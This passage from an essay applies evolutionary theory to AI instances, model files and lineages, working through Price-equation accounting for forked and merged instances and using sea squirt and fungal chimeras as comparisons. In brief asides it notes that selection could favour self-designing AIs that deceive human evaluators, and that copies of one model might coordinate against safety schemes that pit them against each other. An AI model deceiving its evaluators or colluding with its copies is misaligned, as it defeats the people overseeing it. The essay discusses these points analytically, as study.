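The philosopher James Griesemer rejects the second premise because he requires offspring to be made partly from their parents. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is retroviruses, such as HIV, which evolve even though infected cells build the new virus particles from their own materials. When an operator copies a file to another machine, the copy also contains no material from the original, and by the same reasoning this does not rule out evolution.

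The third premise is normally true, and the fourth may be. The fifth is false for the most common kind of AI copy. A chatbot instance usually runs on frozen weights, which don't change in use. Unless it writes something back, it isn't a parent of later instances, because they inherit nothing from it. If it does well, the company may run the file more often, but the additional copies will be the same as if it had done badly, so selection among copies of one frozen file has no heritable differences to act on.

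### The case for the lineage

Someone who favours the lineage can begin from this failure:

1. All copies of a frozen file inherit the same weights.
2. New copies come from the file, and nothing that a running copy does changes them.
3. Heritable differences therefore lie between files, for example between a model and a version that someone fine-tuned from it.
4. Developers keep or retire a file together with all its copies.
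5. So it is the file and its copies, taken together, that succeed or fail.

The second premise is essential. Bacteria of one strain also inherit nearly the same genes, but each cell is a parent, and the strain spreads because its cells divide. We can explain that without treating the strain as one large individual. With frozen weights, the running copies leave no successors of their own, so it makes sense to track the files instead. Janzen's position is stronger here than it was for aphids, because a computer can copy a file without error.

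The second premise stops being true when instances pass memories on to their successors, or when an operator fine-tunes one copy on its own work and starts new copies from the result. The fifth premise in the case for the copy then becomes true, and selection can act on differences among copies.

The hypothetical instances A1 and A2 can illustrate both situations. The operator forked them from A, and both began with a readiness of 1.0 to start further copies. At that point nothing distinguishes them, so it makes no difference to the next generation which one the operator copies. But suppose that A2 has a bad experience with helpers, writes a note about it, and drops to 0.6. The operator prefers A1's work, so she forks A1 three times and A2 once, with their memories. The average readiness was 0.8 for the two parents, and for the four successors it is

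$$\frac{3 \times 1.0 + 0.6}{4} = 0.9$$

Selection between copies has changed the trait. If the operator had instead started four instances from A's saved state, all four would have scored 1.0 regardless of how A1 and A2 performed. A would have been the parent of all four, and A1 and A2 would have had no offspring.

It was unclear earlier whether A1 is A's child or A itself, still running. For the growth rate λ, this turns out not to matter. Suppose that every instance forks once a day and none ever stops. If a fork ends the parent and creates two children, each instance has two offspring at the age of one day. If one branch is the parent carrying on, each instance lives indefinitely and has one child every day. The two equations are

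$$1 = 2\lambda^{-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 = \lambda^{-1} + \lambda^{-2} + \lambda^{-3} + \dots = \frac{1}{\lambda - 1}$$

and both give λ = 2. Someone who wants to predict which type will spread can choose either convention, as long as they stick to it.

### Fitness without offspring

A lineage might also be fit because it lasts. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard, thinking partly of clonal plants, proposed measuring a lineage's fitness by how well it persists relative to others. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle argued in 2014 that survival alone is a kind of natural selection, even among things that never reproduce, because traits that aid survival become more common among the survivors. By this standard, Pando could be very fit without ever producing a seed. Daniel Dennett, reviewing Godfrey-Smith's book in 2011, also wanted a gradient between reproducing more and persisting longer,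 and thought the book gave the idea too little attention.

Rainey applies something like this to AI. He considers three routes by which humans and AI might form a joint evolutionary individual. The first involves AI systems with "persistence without descent". These systems don't reproduce. Developers retrain and update them, and each version keeps the improvements made to the last. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, and calls it non-Darwinian. He says today's large language models broadly fit the description. In his second route, AI systems reproduce, vary and evolve as lineages of their own.

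Whether a model has descendants depends on what we track. A chatbot that a company updates under the same name for years looks like one persisting thing. But if thousands of people download a file of weights and fine-tune it, they produce a branching tree of files, many of which nobody copies again. Rainey's description fits the chatbot much better than the tree.

The main objection to fitness as persistence is that survival can sort things without building anything new. Godfrey-Smith makes the underlying point about metamorphosis, in which one caterpillar becomes one butterfly. This is replacement without multiplication, and a population that doesn't multiply can have fitness differences only if it keeps shrinking. For example, if only a tenth of 1,000 lineages that never branch survive a drought, 100 are left. If a tenth of those survive a disease, 10 are left, and another such trial leaves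 one. Lineages that branch could return to 1,000 after each trial, so a thousand carriers of the first improvement would have a chance to acquire the second.

A defender of selection by persistence can answer that things that persist also change internally. Pando and a retrained model both do, but something other than persistence then builds any adaptations. In Pando this could be selection among trees or cells, while in the model it is training and the engineers' choices. Persistence may be a reasonable measure of how well a lineage has done, but it doesn't explain well how complex adaptations arise.

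### When descendants matter more than present success

A lineage can matter in a different way if AI systems design their own successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this as a tree of possible programs that never ends. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and that amount is the program's fitness. Start with one unit of some program *n*, and let *Zₙ*(*s*) be the total amount of its descendants after *s* generations. Its lineage exponent, where the limit exists, is

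$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

This is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation in the long run.

Suppose program P has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program R and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. P's lineage leads 3 to 2 after one generation, but trails 3 to 4 after two and 3 to 32 after five. P has a lineage exponent of 1 and R has one of 2, so P's share of the population goes to zero even though P itself was fitter than R.

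Harris also shows that average fitness need not rise. In the basic model, programs can design worse and worse successors until fitness falls to zero. To rule this out, he assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that only clones itself. Average fitness then converges to the highest level that any program in the tree can reach or approach, because the clones preserve what an earlier program achieved even if its other successors fail. This result is not necessarily good for people. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of real ability, selection will favour both.

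How well these mathematical results apply to real systems depends on their assumptions. Harris acknowledges that the AIs in his model don't communicate or adjust their designs to what other AIs or people do. Each program also has exactly one parent, so the model can't represent merging.

The model gives a good reason to look beyond a program's current success. It gives a weaker reason to make the lineage the unit of selection, because the exponent is calculated from the fitness of the individual programs in the lineage and can be read as the long-run fitness of the program that founded it. Since Harris's programs are designs, the model doesn't settle whether running copies of one design should count separately.

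### Instance, model or model family

Kulveit uses Pando to question what people mean when they say that "an AI" is scheming or trying to preserve its goals. He offers three main candidates for the individual: the instance in one conversation, the model (all the conversations that run on the same weights), and the model family, which keeps its name and much of its character through updates. For fitness, these correspond roughly to the copy, the copies of one file, and the lineage.

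His question goes beyond fitness, though, since he mainly wants to know who is acting and who might coordinate with whom. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. A real fight is hard because each side has too much information about the other. Safety schemes that set AIs against each other may have a similar problem if the AIs are copies of one model. But copies that act as a single player may still be separate individuals for selection.

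Kulveit also distinguishes a model from the characters it can play. One set of weights can support several characters, and he thinks developers could probably recreate a character fairly well by fine-tuning a different model on enough examples of its behaviour. A character moved this way would have its own line of descent, running through unrelated sets of weights.

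## Counting fitness when a successor has several ancestors

When an instance forks, the growth rate λ is the same whether one branch counts as the parent carrying on or both count as children. Merging is harder to account for. In the example with A, B and C, the operator copied A, leaving A1 and A2, and merged B and C into M. The average readiness to start further copies rose from 0.6 to 0.8. How much of that rise we attribute to selection depends on how we divide credit for M between B and C.

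### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in any measured trait into a part due to selection and a remainder. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

- *z* is an ancestor's value for the trait, and *z̄* is the average over all ancestors.
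- Δ*z̄* is the descendants' average minus the ancestors' average.
- *w* is an ancestor's fitness, meaning the number of descendants that the observer credits to it, and *w̄* is average fitness.
- Δ*z* is the average value among an ancestor's descendants minus the ancestor's own value.
- E is an average over ancestors. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance, is the average of *w* × *z* minus *w̄* × *z̄*.

The first term is selection, and it is positive if ancestors with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term, usually called transmission, is the change that arises because descendants differ from their own ancestors. Frank stresses that it has to cover everything the first term leaves out, including the effects of lightning strikes and new sources of food.

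The earlier case of A1 and A2 is a simple test. The operator forked A1 (readiness 1.0) three times and A2 (0.6) once, so average fitness was 2 and average readiness was 0.8. The average of *w* × *z* was (3 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.6)/2 = 1.8, so the covariance was 1.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2. Dividing by average fitness gives 0.1, which accounts for all of the rise in average readiness from 0.8 to 0.9. If every fork had started 0.05 below its parent, the second term would have been −0.05 and average readiness would have risen by only 0.05.

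Each descendant in that case has one ancestor, as the usual derivation requires. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) links each offspring to only one parent, but M has two.

### Half credit

One remedy is to divide M between its parents. Frank allows this, giving each ancestor a fraction of any descendant it shares with other ancestors. If B and C each get half of M, the calculation is as follows.

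| Ancestor | *z* | *w* | *w* × *z* | Descendants' average | Δ*z* | *w* × Δ*z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | ½ | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | ½ | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | | | 0 |

The selection term is 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2 and the transmission term is zero, so selection accounts for the entire rise. A's fitness is 2 even if A1 is A itself, because biologists usually count a surviving individual as one of its own offspring, as *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* does.

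### Full credit and the third term

B and C could also each claim the whole of M, as human parents do when they say how many children they have. A then has a fitness of 2, B and C have 1 each, and average fitness is 4/3. The average of *w* × *z* is 2.8/3, and the selection term is

$$\frac{2.8/3 - (4/3)\times 0.6}{4/3} = 0.1$$

Transmission is still zero, because B's loss and C's gain cancel. But readiness rose by 0.2, so half of the rise is missing.

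Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, solve this by allowing any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants. Let *c* be the number of descendants linked to an ancestor, *d* the number of ancestors linked to a descendant, and *z′* a descendant's trait value. With each count of links divided by its average, the equation is

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,z)}{\bar{c}} + \mathrm{E}_{\text{links}}(z'-z) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d,z')}{\bar{d}}$$

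The middle term is the average change along a link. The example has four links: A to A1, A to A2, B to M and C to M. The equation gets from the ancestors' average to the descendants' average in three steps:

1. The plain average of the ancestors is 0.6. Counting each ancestor once per link gives (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.7. The difference, 0.1, is the selection term.
2. Moving along the links from ancestors to descendants gives (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4, which is also 0.7. The transmission term is therefore zero.
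3. M appears twice in that sum because it has two ancestors. Counting each descendant once gives (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8. The third term is the remaining 0.1.

The third term corrects for counting M twice. It is positive here because the descendant with the extra ancestor has less of the trait than the others. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, restates the equation without dividing by *d̄*. That version is exact only if descendants average one ancestor each, and in this example it would give a rise of 0.27.

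### Counting B and C as one individual

Suppose B and C had been sharing a memory for so long that an observer counts them as one individual from the start, with their average readiness of 0.4. The population then begins with two members, at 1.0 and 0.4, and an average of 0.7. It ends with the same three successors and the same average of 0.8. The change is now 0.1, and all of it is due to selection, because A leaves two successors and the pair leaves one.

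| How the observer counts | Starting average | Total change | Selection | Transmission | Third term | Variance in relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C get half of M each | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C each get all of M | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| B and C are one individual | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

The last column shows the variance in relative fitness, a common measure of the strength of selection. Relative fitness is an individual's fitness divided by the average, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In LaGatta's modern version of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, selection raises average relative fitness by exactly this variance. By this measure, selection is four times as strong with half credit as with full credit, although the operator did the same things in both cases.

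The amount of selection has no single value until we settle what counts as an individual and how to divide credit for a merged successor among its ancestors. The observers behind these rows differ on those two points, even when they agree on every event and trait value.

### When full credit misleads

Full credit can mislead if someone reports the selection term without the third term. Suppose ten instances pool their weights and produce ten successors, each descended from all ten. Ten other instances work alone and fork once each, leaving twenty. Full credit gives each pooler a fitness of ten and each of the others a fitness of two, even though poolers have gone from half of the population to a third.

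With shared credit, each pooler has a fitness of 1 (a tenth of the credit for each of ten successors) and each loner has a fitness of 2. The selection term for the trait "pools its weights" is −0.17, which matches the fall in the poolers' share. With full credit, each pooler has a fitness of 10 because it is an ancestor of all ten pooled successors. The selection term becomes +0.33, and a third term of −0.5 brings the total back to −0.17. Anyone who looked only at the selection term would conclude that selection strongly favours pooling, even though poolers are becoming rarer.

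Shared credit is better for predicting how common a type of instance will be. Full credit makes more sense if each ancestor passes on something whole. For example, if ten instances each put one note in a shared memory and ten successors read all the notes, each note has ten readers, so ten is the right count for each.

### Unequal shares and newcomers

Credit can also be shared unequally. Suppose the operator mixes B and C in the ratio 3:1, so that M scores 0.5. The average readiness then rises by 0.233. If B gets three quarters of the credit for M and C gets one quarter, selection accounts for all of the rise. If they still get half each, selection accounts for 0.2 and transmission for 0.033. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) accommodates such shares, since it allows arbitrary weights for parents and offspring, and more than two parents per offspring.

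The right weights are hard to find. Abrantes and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a web-shopping model. The child's mathematics score was midway between its parents' scores, which suggests equal shares, but its shopping score was about 98% of the way from the mathematics parent's score to the shopping parent's. No single division of credit fits both traits. An observer could divide credit separately for each trait, but a parent might then have more offspring for one trait than for another.

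A successor can also have no ancestor in the population. For example, the operator might add N, an instance of another company's model, with a readiness of 0.2. The average readiness of the four successors is then 0.65, only 0.05 above where it started. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* points out that ecologists can account for migrants by adding terms for arrivals and departures, but that migrants are harder to fit into the Price equation because it depends on a map from ancestors to descendants.

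Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equation gives N zero links. With full credit for M, selection is 0.1 as before and the third term is −0.05. That figure combines two effects, since counting M twice and adding N both contribute to it. Frank's simplified version keeps newcomers separate. A quarter of the successors are unconnected to the original population, so with half credit the change is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times(0.2 - 0.6) = 0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$$

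This version is easier to read when an operator merges some instances and brings in others during the same period.

### What the equation cannot settle

The Price equation has critics. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, following Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, call it a mathematical tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a remark by the footballer Johan Cruyff that the secret of success is to score one more goal than the other side. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, and believes he was the first to call it one. In his view it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. Gardner likewise values it mainly as a general theory of selection, and less as a way to predict evolution. (The "Generalized Price equation" in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* is a separate extension, which reconnects Price's equation with the statistics from which it borrows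 its terms.)

Because the equation is a tautology, it balances for any map from ancestors to descendants, and Frank accepts that the map can be entirely arbitrary. That an account of the merged instance M adds up is therefore no evidence that it is right. Any reason to prefer one account, beyond convention, has to come from outside the equation.

The equation also covers only one step. Predicting the generation after A1, A2 and M requires knowing whether the operator will copy them or merge them again. Frank answers this complaint by arguing that any method needs the same information.

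### Why sexual species avoid the trouble

Biologists rarely worry about how to divide credit for a fawn between its two parents. If every descendant has the same number of ancestors, *d* doesn't vary, so its covariance with any trait is zero and the third term disappears. Half credit and full credit also give the same result, because halving every parent's fitness halves the average too and leaves relative fitness unchanged. *The Price Equation* (2015) can therefore deal with sexual reproduction in a footnote, with an instruction to divide by two.

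Price wrote that an early form of his equation held "even for imaginary species with more than two sexes". A population of AI instances in which every successor came from a merge of exactly ten others would be such a species, and it would cause no difficulty. Difficulty arises only when successors differ in how many ancestors they have and that number correlates with the trait. If M had scored 1.0, like A1 and A2, the third term would have been zero despite the merge.

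A few animals mix the two kinds of descent. A male honeybee develops from an unfertilised egg, so he has a mother and no father, while his sisters have both. The rule in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* divides a parent's contribution by the number of chromosome sets in the offspring. The queen therefore gets half credit for a daughter, who has one set from each parent, and full credit for a son, whose only set came from her.

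The rule works because biologists know exactly how many chromosome sets each parent supplies. Each ancestor's share is also known in a plain average of weights, at least for the weights themselves, but not in a summary that blends several helpers' reports.

### Jenkin's objection

Merging also affects how much variation is left for later selection to act on. Darwin faced a version of this problem because many naturalists of his time believed in blending inheritance, in which a child's traits are roughly the average of its parents'. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that blending would swamp any rare improvement before selection could spread it, and in 1869 Darwin told Alfred Russel Wallace that Jenkin's arguments had convinced him.

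Suppose one animal has a new trait at strength 1 and all the others have it at 0. If it and its descendants mate with ordinary animals, its young have the trait at ½, its grandchildren at ¼, and its descendants after ten generations at about a thousandth. In a steady population, each animal leaves two young on average, so the number of descendants doubles each time the trait halves, and the total amount of the trait stays the same. Blending therefore leaves the population's average unchanged but removes the differences between individuals that selection needs.

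In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Fisher calculated that, with random mating, blending inheritance halves the variance in every generation. New differences would have to replace that half each generation to keep the variance steady. Real inheritance avoids this loss because genes pass on whole. Crossing red and white flowers may give pink ones, but crossing two of the pink ones can produce red and white flowers again.

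Averaging weights, as in a model soup or a round of federated averaging, is closer to the blending inheritance Jenkin assumed than to genetic inheritance. Passing on an adapter or a note unchanged is more like passing on a gene.

### How fast merging removes variance

Suppose that a successor's trait is the plain average of *k* parents' traits, and that the parents are independent draws from a population with variance *V*. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, and dividing a quantity by *k* divides its variance by *k*². The variance among successors is therefore

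$$\frac{1}{k^2}\,(kV) = \frac{V}{k}$$

When parents contribute equal shares, two parents leave half of the variance, as Fisher found, and ten leave a tenth. For unequal shares *a*₁, *a*₂, … that add up to 1, the remaining variance is *V* times the sum of their squares. An 80:20 mix keeps 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the variance. In the earlier federated averaging example, devices with 100 and 300 examples had shares of ¼ and ¾, which would keep 62.5%.

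Parents are often not independent. If the traits of two parents have a correlation of *r*, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right) = \frac{V + V + 2rV}{4} = \frac{1+r}{2}\,V$$

An operator who merges similar models loses less variance. If *r* is 0.8, 90% of the variance remains, and if *r* is 1, all of it does. Current merging methods work best between related models, which may raise *r* in a population with many separate branches. Pairing models so that each is strong where the other is weak, as Abrantes and colleagues' method does, tends to make *r* negative for a particular skill. At *r* = −0.5, a quarter of the variance in that skill remains.

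We can calculate how much this slows selection from another form of Price's first term, which Frank traces to Price's original paper. The covariance equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait, which is the number of extra descendants for each extra unit of the trait. If the slope and average fitness stay the same, halving the variance halves the response to selection.

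### A hundred instances in ten pools

Suppose 100 instances have a heritable trait, with a value of 1 in fifty of them and 0 in the other fifty. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. An operator sorts the instances at random into ten pools of ten, averages the trait within each pool and gives every member that average. There are still 100 instances, but they have at most ten different values.

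The expected share of the variance that survives is one eleventh, slightly less than the tenth given by the 1/*k* rule, because the pools divide a fixed set of 100 instead of drawing independently from an unlimited supply. The variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.023, and a typical instance's distance from the average falls from 0.5 to about 0.15.

All of the remaining variance lies between pools. Price's equation can be applied again inside each group, a step that Frank credits with clearing up much of the confusion over group selection in the 1970s. For pools of equal size, it divides the covariance in two:

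$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \mathrm{Cov}(W,Z) + \text{average within-pool } \mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$$

Here *Z* is a pool's average trait and *W* is the average fitness of its members, one of two things biologists mean by the fitness of a group. After full pooling, all members of a pool have the same *z*, so every within-pool covariance is zero. If the operator adds four copies of one member and deletes four other members, the pool still has ten instances and nothing heritable changes. She can change the average trait across all pools only by letting some pools leave more successors than others.

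The average depends heavily on whether she selects before or after pooling. If she picks the ten best instances and then pools them, their average is 1.0. If she pools first and then keeps the best pool, the expected average is about 0.73, because the best of ten random pools will usually contain seven or eight instances that started at 1.

Partial pooling has a milder effect. If each instance moves only halfway to its pool's average, within-pool differences halve and within-pool variance falls to a quarter. About 32% of the original variance then remains, and less than a third of that lies between pools, so selection among individual instances would still have plenty of variation to act on.

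How much variance remains after several rounds depends on whether the pools stay together. If the operator reshuffles the instances into new pools each time, the variance falls by a factor of about eleven per round, and less than a thousandth is left after three rounds. If the pools are permanent, the second round changes nothing, because the members of each pool are already alike.

### How well the calculation fits real merges

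These figures hold only if a merged successor's trait is the average of its parents' traits, but the shopping score in Abrantes and colleagues' merge was far above that average. If the two parents are the only ancestors counted, and each gets half the credit for their one descendant, the entire 42-point rise comes from transmission rather than selection.

Yet selection was at work, because the method tried 1,000 candidates and kept those that did well. It acted on candidates listed as neither ancestors nor descendants. The Price equation measures selection only among the individuals counted at the start, so a study of merging needs to count the candidates as well as the surviving models.

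Merges can also produce something that no parent had. The same researchers' merged image generator, for example, treated Japanese and English captions more alike than any parent did. A result outside the parents' range can add variation, and ordinary scatter around the parents' average also helps to maintain it. If successors of the same parents differ among themselves with variance *S*, a round of two-parent merging changes the overall variance from *V* to *V*/2 + *S*, so the variance stays the same when *S* is half of *V*. In sexual species, the reshuffling of genes supplies this scatter among siblings. Abrantes and colleagues' method also produces scatter, because it draws the mixing ratio and split point at random. A round of federated averaging produces none, because it makes one model and sends it to everyone.

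Finally, instances diverge again as they work, if they can keep what they learn. Let *U* be the heritable variance that independent experience adds between one merge and the next. With *k* parents and reshuffled pools, the variance just before a merge settles where the loss and the gain balance:

$$V^{*} = \frac{V^{*}}{k} + U \quad\Rightarrow\quad V^{*} = \frac{k}{k-1}\,U$$

For two parents this is 2*U*, so half of the variation is new and half is inherited from earlier rounds. For ten it is about 1.1*U*, and roughly 90% of the variation is new. Merging many parents therefore still leaves individual differences for selection to act on before the next merge, but most of them come from what the instances have just learned.

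With permanent pools, experience also drives the pools apart. Each round adds about *U*/10 to the variance between pools of ten, and no later merge removes it. If *U* is a tenth of the original variance, about 55% of all heritable variance lies between pools just before the first merge after the initial pooling, when that share is at its lowest. After ten more merges the figure is about 70%, and it keeps rising as long as the pools don't mix.

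## What biology does with organisms that fuse

Averaging gives every member of a pool the same trait, so selection can no longer act on differences between members. Some animals, fungi and slime moulds also merge, but biologists can usually still tell which partner left which offspring, because the partners' cells, or at least the nuclei, can stay separate after the bodies join.

### Sea squirts that share a bloodstream

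*Botryllus schlosseri* is a sea squirt, a small filter-feeding animal that lives fixed to surfaces in shallow water. A swimming larva settles and turns into a body called a zooid. Every week, each zooid grows one to four buds that replace it. This produces a colony of genetically identical zooids that share a network of blood vessels.

When two colonies grow into contact, their vessels either join or become inflamed and stay apart. *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition in a basal chordate* (Fentress and De Tomaso, 2023) explains that a single gene, *fuhc*, controls the outcome. The gene has many versions, and each colony carries two copies. Two colonies fuse if they share at least one version.

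After fusion, germline stem cells, which produce eggs and sperm, can travel through the shared vessels and settle in the other colony's buds. Blood-forming cells can cross too, but other body tissues stay where they are. So a zooid can have a body of one genotype and make sperm of the other.

When two genetically different *Botryllus* colonies fuse, they thus form a chimera, a body made of cells from two or more genetically different individuals. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes a breeding experiment that detected the foreign stem cells. One colony had the genotype AAbb for two pigment genes, and the other had aaBB. The colonies fused for a few days, and then the experimenters separated them and crossed each with an aabb colony. An AAbb colony's own cells can pass on only A and b, but some of its young inherited a and B from it, so those alleles must have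 come from its former partner's stem cells. Such young kept appearing for 15 weekly generations of buds. In a few cases, all of a colony's young came from its partner's cells.

In *Heritable germ and somatic cell lineage competitions in chimeric colonial protochordates*, Stoner, Rinkevich and Weissman (1999) identified which partner had supplied each tissue by using microsatellites, short repeated stretches of DNA that differ between individuals. They found that cell lines competed for places in both the gonads and the other organs. The competition followed a ranking, with the same winners in repeated pairings, and the ability to win was heritable.

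Laird, De Tomaso and Weissman (2005), in *Stem Cells Are Units of Natural Selection in a Colonial Ascidian*, tested the cells more directly by transplanting them between colonies and found the same rankings. This suggests that the winning colony was not simply healthier. A single transplanted stem cell contributed to the body or to the germ line, but never to both. Laird and colleagues concluded that stem cell lineages are "legitimate units of natural selection".

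Most fusions do not end in a complete takeover. Fentress and De Tomaso fused each pair of genotypes three times, using fresh pieces of the colonies, and checked the genotype of ten testes each time. They counted a takeover only if every testis came from the same partner, which happened in 15% of the pairs that could fuse. In the laboratory, stem cells from winning genotypes moved faster and in larger clusters than those from losing genotypes. If two partners compete equally well, both produce eggs and sperm throughout the fused colony.

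### The stem cell or the colony it came from?

Stem cell lines meet Lewontin's three conditions. They differ in how well they compete, the better competitors produce more of the eggs and sperm, and their descendants keep that ability. But one could credit a winning line's success to the colony where it began. A cuckoo that lays an egg in a warbler's nest gains offspring from the warbler's work, and we can explain the cuckoo's success without treating the egg as the unit of selection. A colony whose stem cells take over its partner's gonads could be a similar parasite.

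The two descriptions lead to different conclusions when a cell line outlasts its colony. After fusion, one partner's zooids sometimes shrink and disappear, while the surviving partner's body produces only the vanished partner's eggs and sperm. Counting surviving colonies would then misidentify which partner is reproducing.

Counting genets would still work, since a genet includes its cells even when they live in another body. Counting stem cell lines would give a different answer only if stem cells from the same egg mutated and began to compete with one another.

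Biologists still treat the individual as a unit of selection, even after naming stem cells as units. De Tomaso co-wrote the 2005 paper, but when he and Fentress discussed competition among body cells in 2023, they stressed that selection also acts on the individual. Rinkevich (2000), who had worked with Stoner on the 1999 experiments, lists at least six types of unit besides the individual, including fragments of DNA and single cells that can grow into whole bodies.

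### How recognition limits fusion to kin

The *fuhc* gene has so many versions that it mostly limits fusion to relatives. Suppose one parent has versions *a* and *b* and the other has *c* and *d*. Their young can be *ac*, *ad*, *bc* or *bd*. Full siblings can fuse three times out of four, because only pairs such as *ac* and *bd* share no version. Half-siblings whose other parents share no version can fuse half of the time.

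Unrelated colonies rarely match. If a population had 100 equally common versions and every colony carried two different ones, the chance that two unrelated colonies could fuse would be

$$1-\frac{98}{100}\times\frac{97}{99}\approx 0.04$$

*High fusion rates among sibling Botryllus schlosseri recruits* cites a laboratory study in which siblings from the same clutch fused about half the time, close to the figure for half-siblings. It also gives field survey estimates that 10 to 20% of colonies are natural chimeras.

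The usual explanation for such recognition systems is that they protect a body from parasitic cells of its own species. In *Somatic cell parasitism and the evolution of somatic tissue compatibility*, Buss (1982) gave early evidence of such parasites, reporting a parasitic cell line in a natural population of the slime mould *Dictyostelium mucoroides*. In such slime moulds, separate cells gather to form a stalk topped with spores, and the stalk cells die without reproducing. A cell line that gets into the spores while supplying less than its share of the stalk gains at the others' expense. Buss also discussed how such parasites could favour recognition systems.

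Stoner and colleagues see their sea squirt results as support for the same idea, because *fuhc* largely limits the strongest competitors to fusing with relatives, which reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Each of a colony's own young carries half of its genes, and each of its full sibling's young carries a quarter on average. If a colony loses its entire germ line to a full sibling and the number of young stays the same, it therefore still passes on about half as many copies of its genes as it would have through its own young. If it loses to an unrelated colony, it passes on essentially none.

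Ross Crozier, an evolutionary biologist, saw a problem with this explanation. If fusion is useful, perhaps because larger bodies survive better, a colony with a rare version of the recognition gene will do badly because it finds few partners. Common versions should then spread until nearly everyone can fuse. Parasites could give rare versions an advantage, but early models of that idea produced less diversity than real populations have. Some animals are also less strict about fusing only with relatives. *Nonclonal coloniality* describes *Ectopleura larynx*, a relative of jellyfish whose colonies can form when separate, sexually produced polyps fuse.

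### What happens when a fungus fuses freely

Many fungi grow as threads that branch and join into a network called a mycelium. In the mould *Neurospora crassa*, nuclei can move through parts of this network. Threads from two individuals can also join, putting both sets of nuclei in one body. A fungus with genetically different nuclei is called a heterokaryon.

*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) reports a test of how free fusion affects selection. The experiment used eight lines of an ordinary strain that fuses and eight of a mutant strain that cannot. Each round began with asexual spores spread evenly at about 285,000 per square centimetre. The young colonies of the ordinary strain all merged into one body, while each mutant spore grew into a separate colony.

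After 31 rounds, the lines that could not fuse still produced about as many spores as their ancestor. All eight fusing lines produced fewer, on average a third as many as the ancestor.

This happened because fusion let nuclei compete with each other within a colony. A nucleus in a separate colony leaves more descendants if the whole colony grows well and makes many spores. In the fused culture, a nucleus can also leave more descendants by getting into a larger share of the spores while contributing less to growth.

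Price's equation describes the same contrast when it is used to divide selection into within-group and between-group parts. A colony grown from one spore contains almost no genetic variation, so nearly all selection happens between colonies. The fused culture is a single group, so all selection happens among the nuclei inside it.

Every fusing line contained at least one type that made fewer spores when grown alone. Bastiaans and colleagues mixed evolved types with their ancestor at a ratio of one to nine. Most of the low-yielding types increased their share of the spores, mainly by reducing the ancestor's output, with little increase in their own. Crosses with the ancestor suggested that a single mutation in a nucleus caused the cheating in each cheater tested.

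The two strains differed in more than their recent history, so the researchers also tested three evolved types against a nearly identical version of the ancestor that the evolved types could not fuse with. The cheaters lost their advantage but still kept pace with the ancestor, even though two of them made only about 1/64 and 1/7 as many spores as it did when grown alone. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that the cheaters absorbed enzymes the ancestor released or the contents of its dying cells, which would mean that preventing fusion does not prevent all cheating.

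*Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus* later found that the cheaters had all lost the ability to start a fusion, but other threads could still fuse with them. They therefore contributed less to the feeding network and put more of their nuclei into the parts that make spores.

Cheaters did not always take over. After ten more rounds, seven of the eight fusing lines still contained both cheaters and cooperative types. In line 10, a cheater gained only when rare and lost ground at the highest frequency tested. In line 13, a cheater had the advantage at every frequency tested and completely replaced the cooperative type. The whole culture became less productive, so predicting that replacement would have required tracking the nuclei.

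Booth (2014), in *Populations and Individuals in Heterokaryotic Fungi*, argues that whole fungi and the nuclei inside them both meet Godfrey-Smith's minimal requirements for a Darwinian population, because both vary and reproduce. In nature, recognition genes keep most *Neurospora* from fusing with genetically different individuals, and new colonies often start from single spores. These restrict competition among nuclei, so more of the selection acts on whole fungi.

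### A slime mould that passes on what it learned

In sea squirts and fungi, the competing parts differ in their DNA. Shared AI memories are more like learned behaviour, so the yellow slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a closer comparison. Each mould is one cell with thousands of nuclei and can spread over about a square metre. It can break into pieces and fuse with other moulds.

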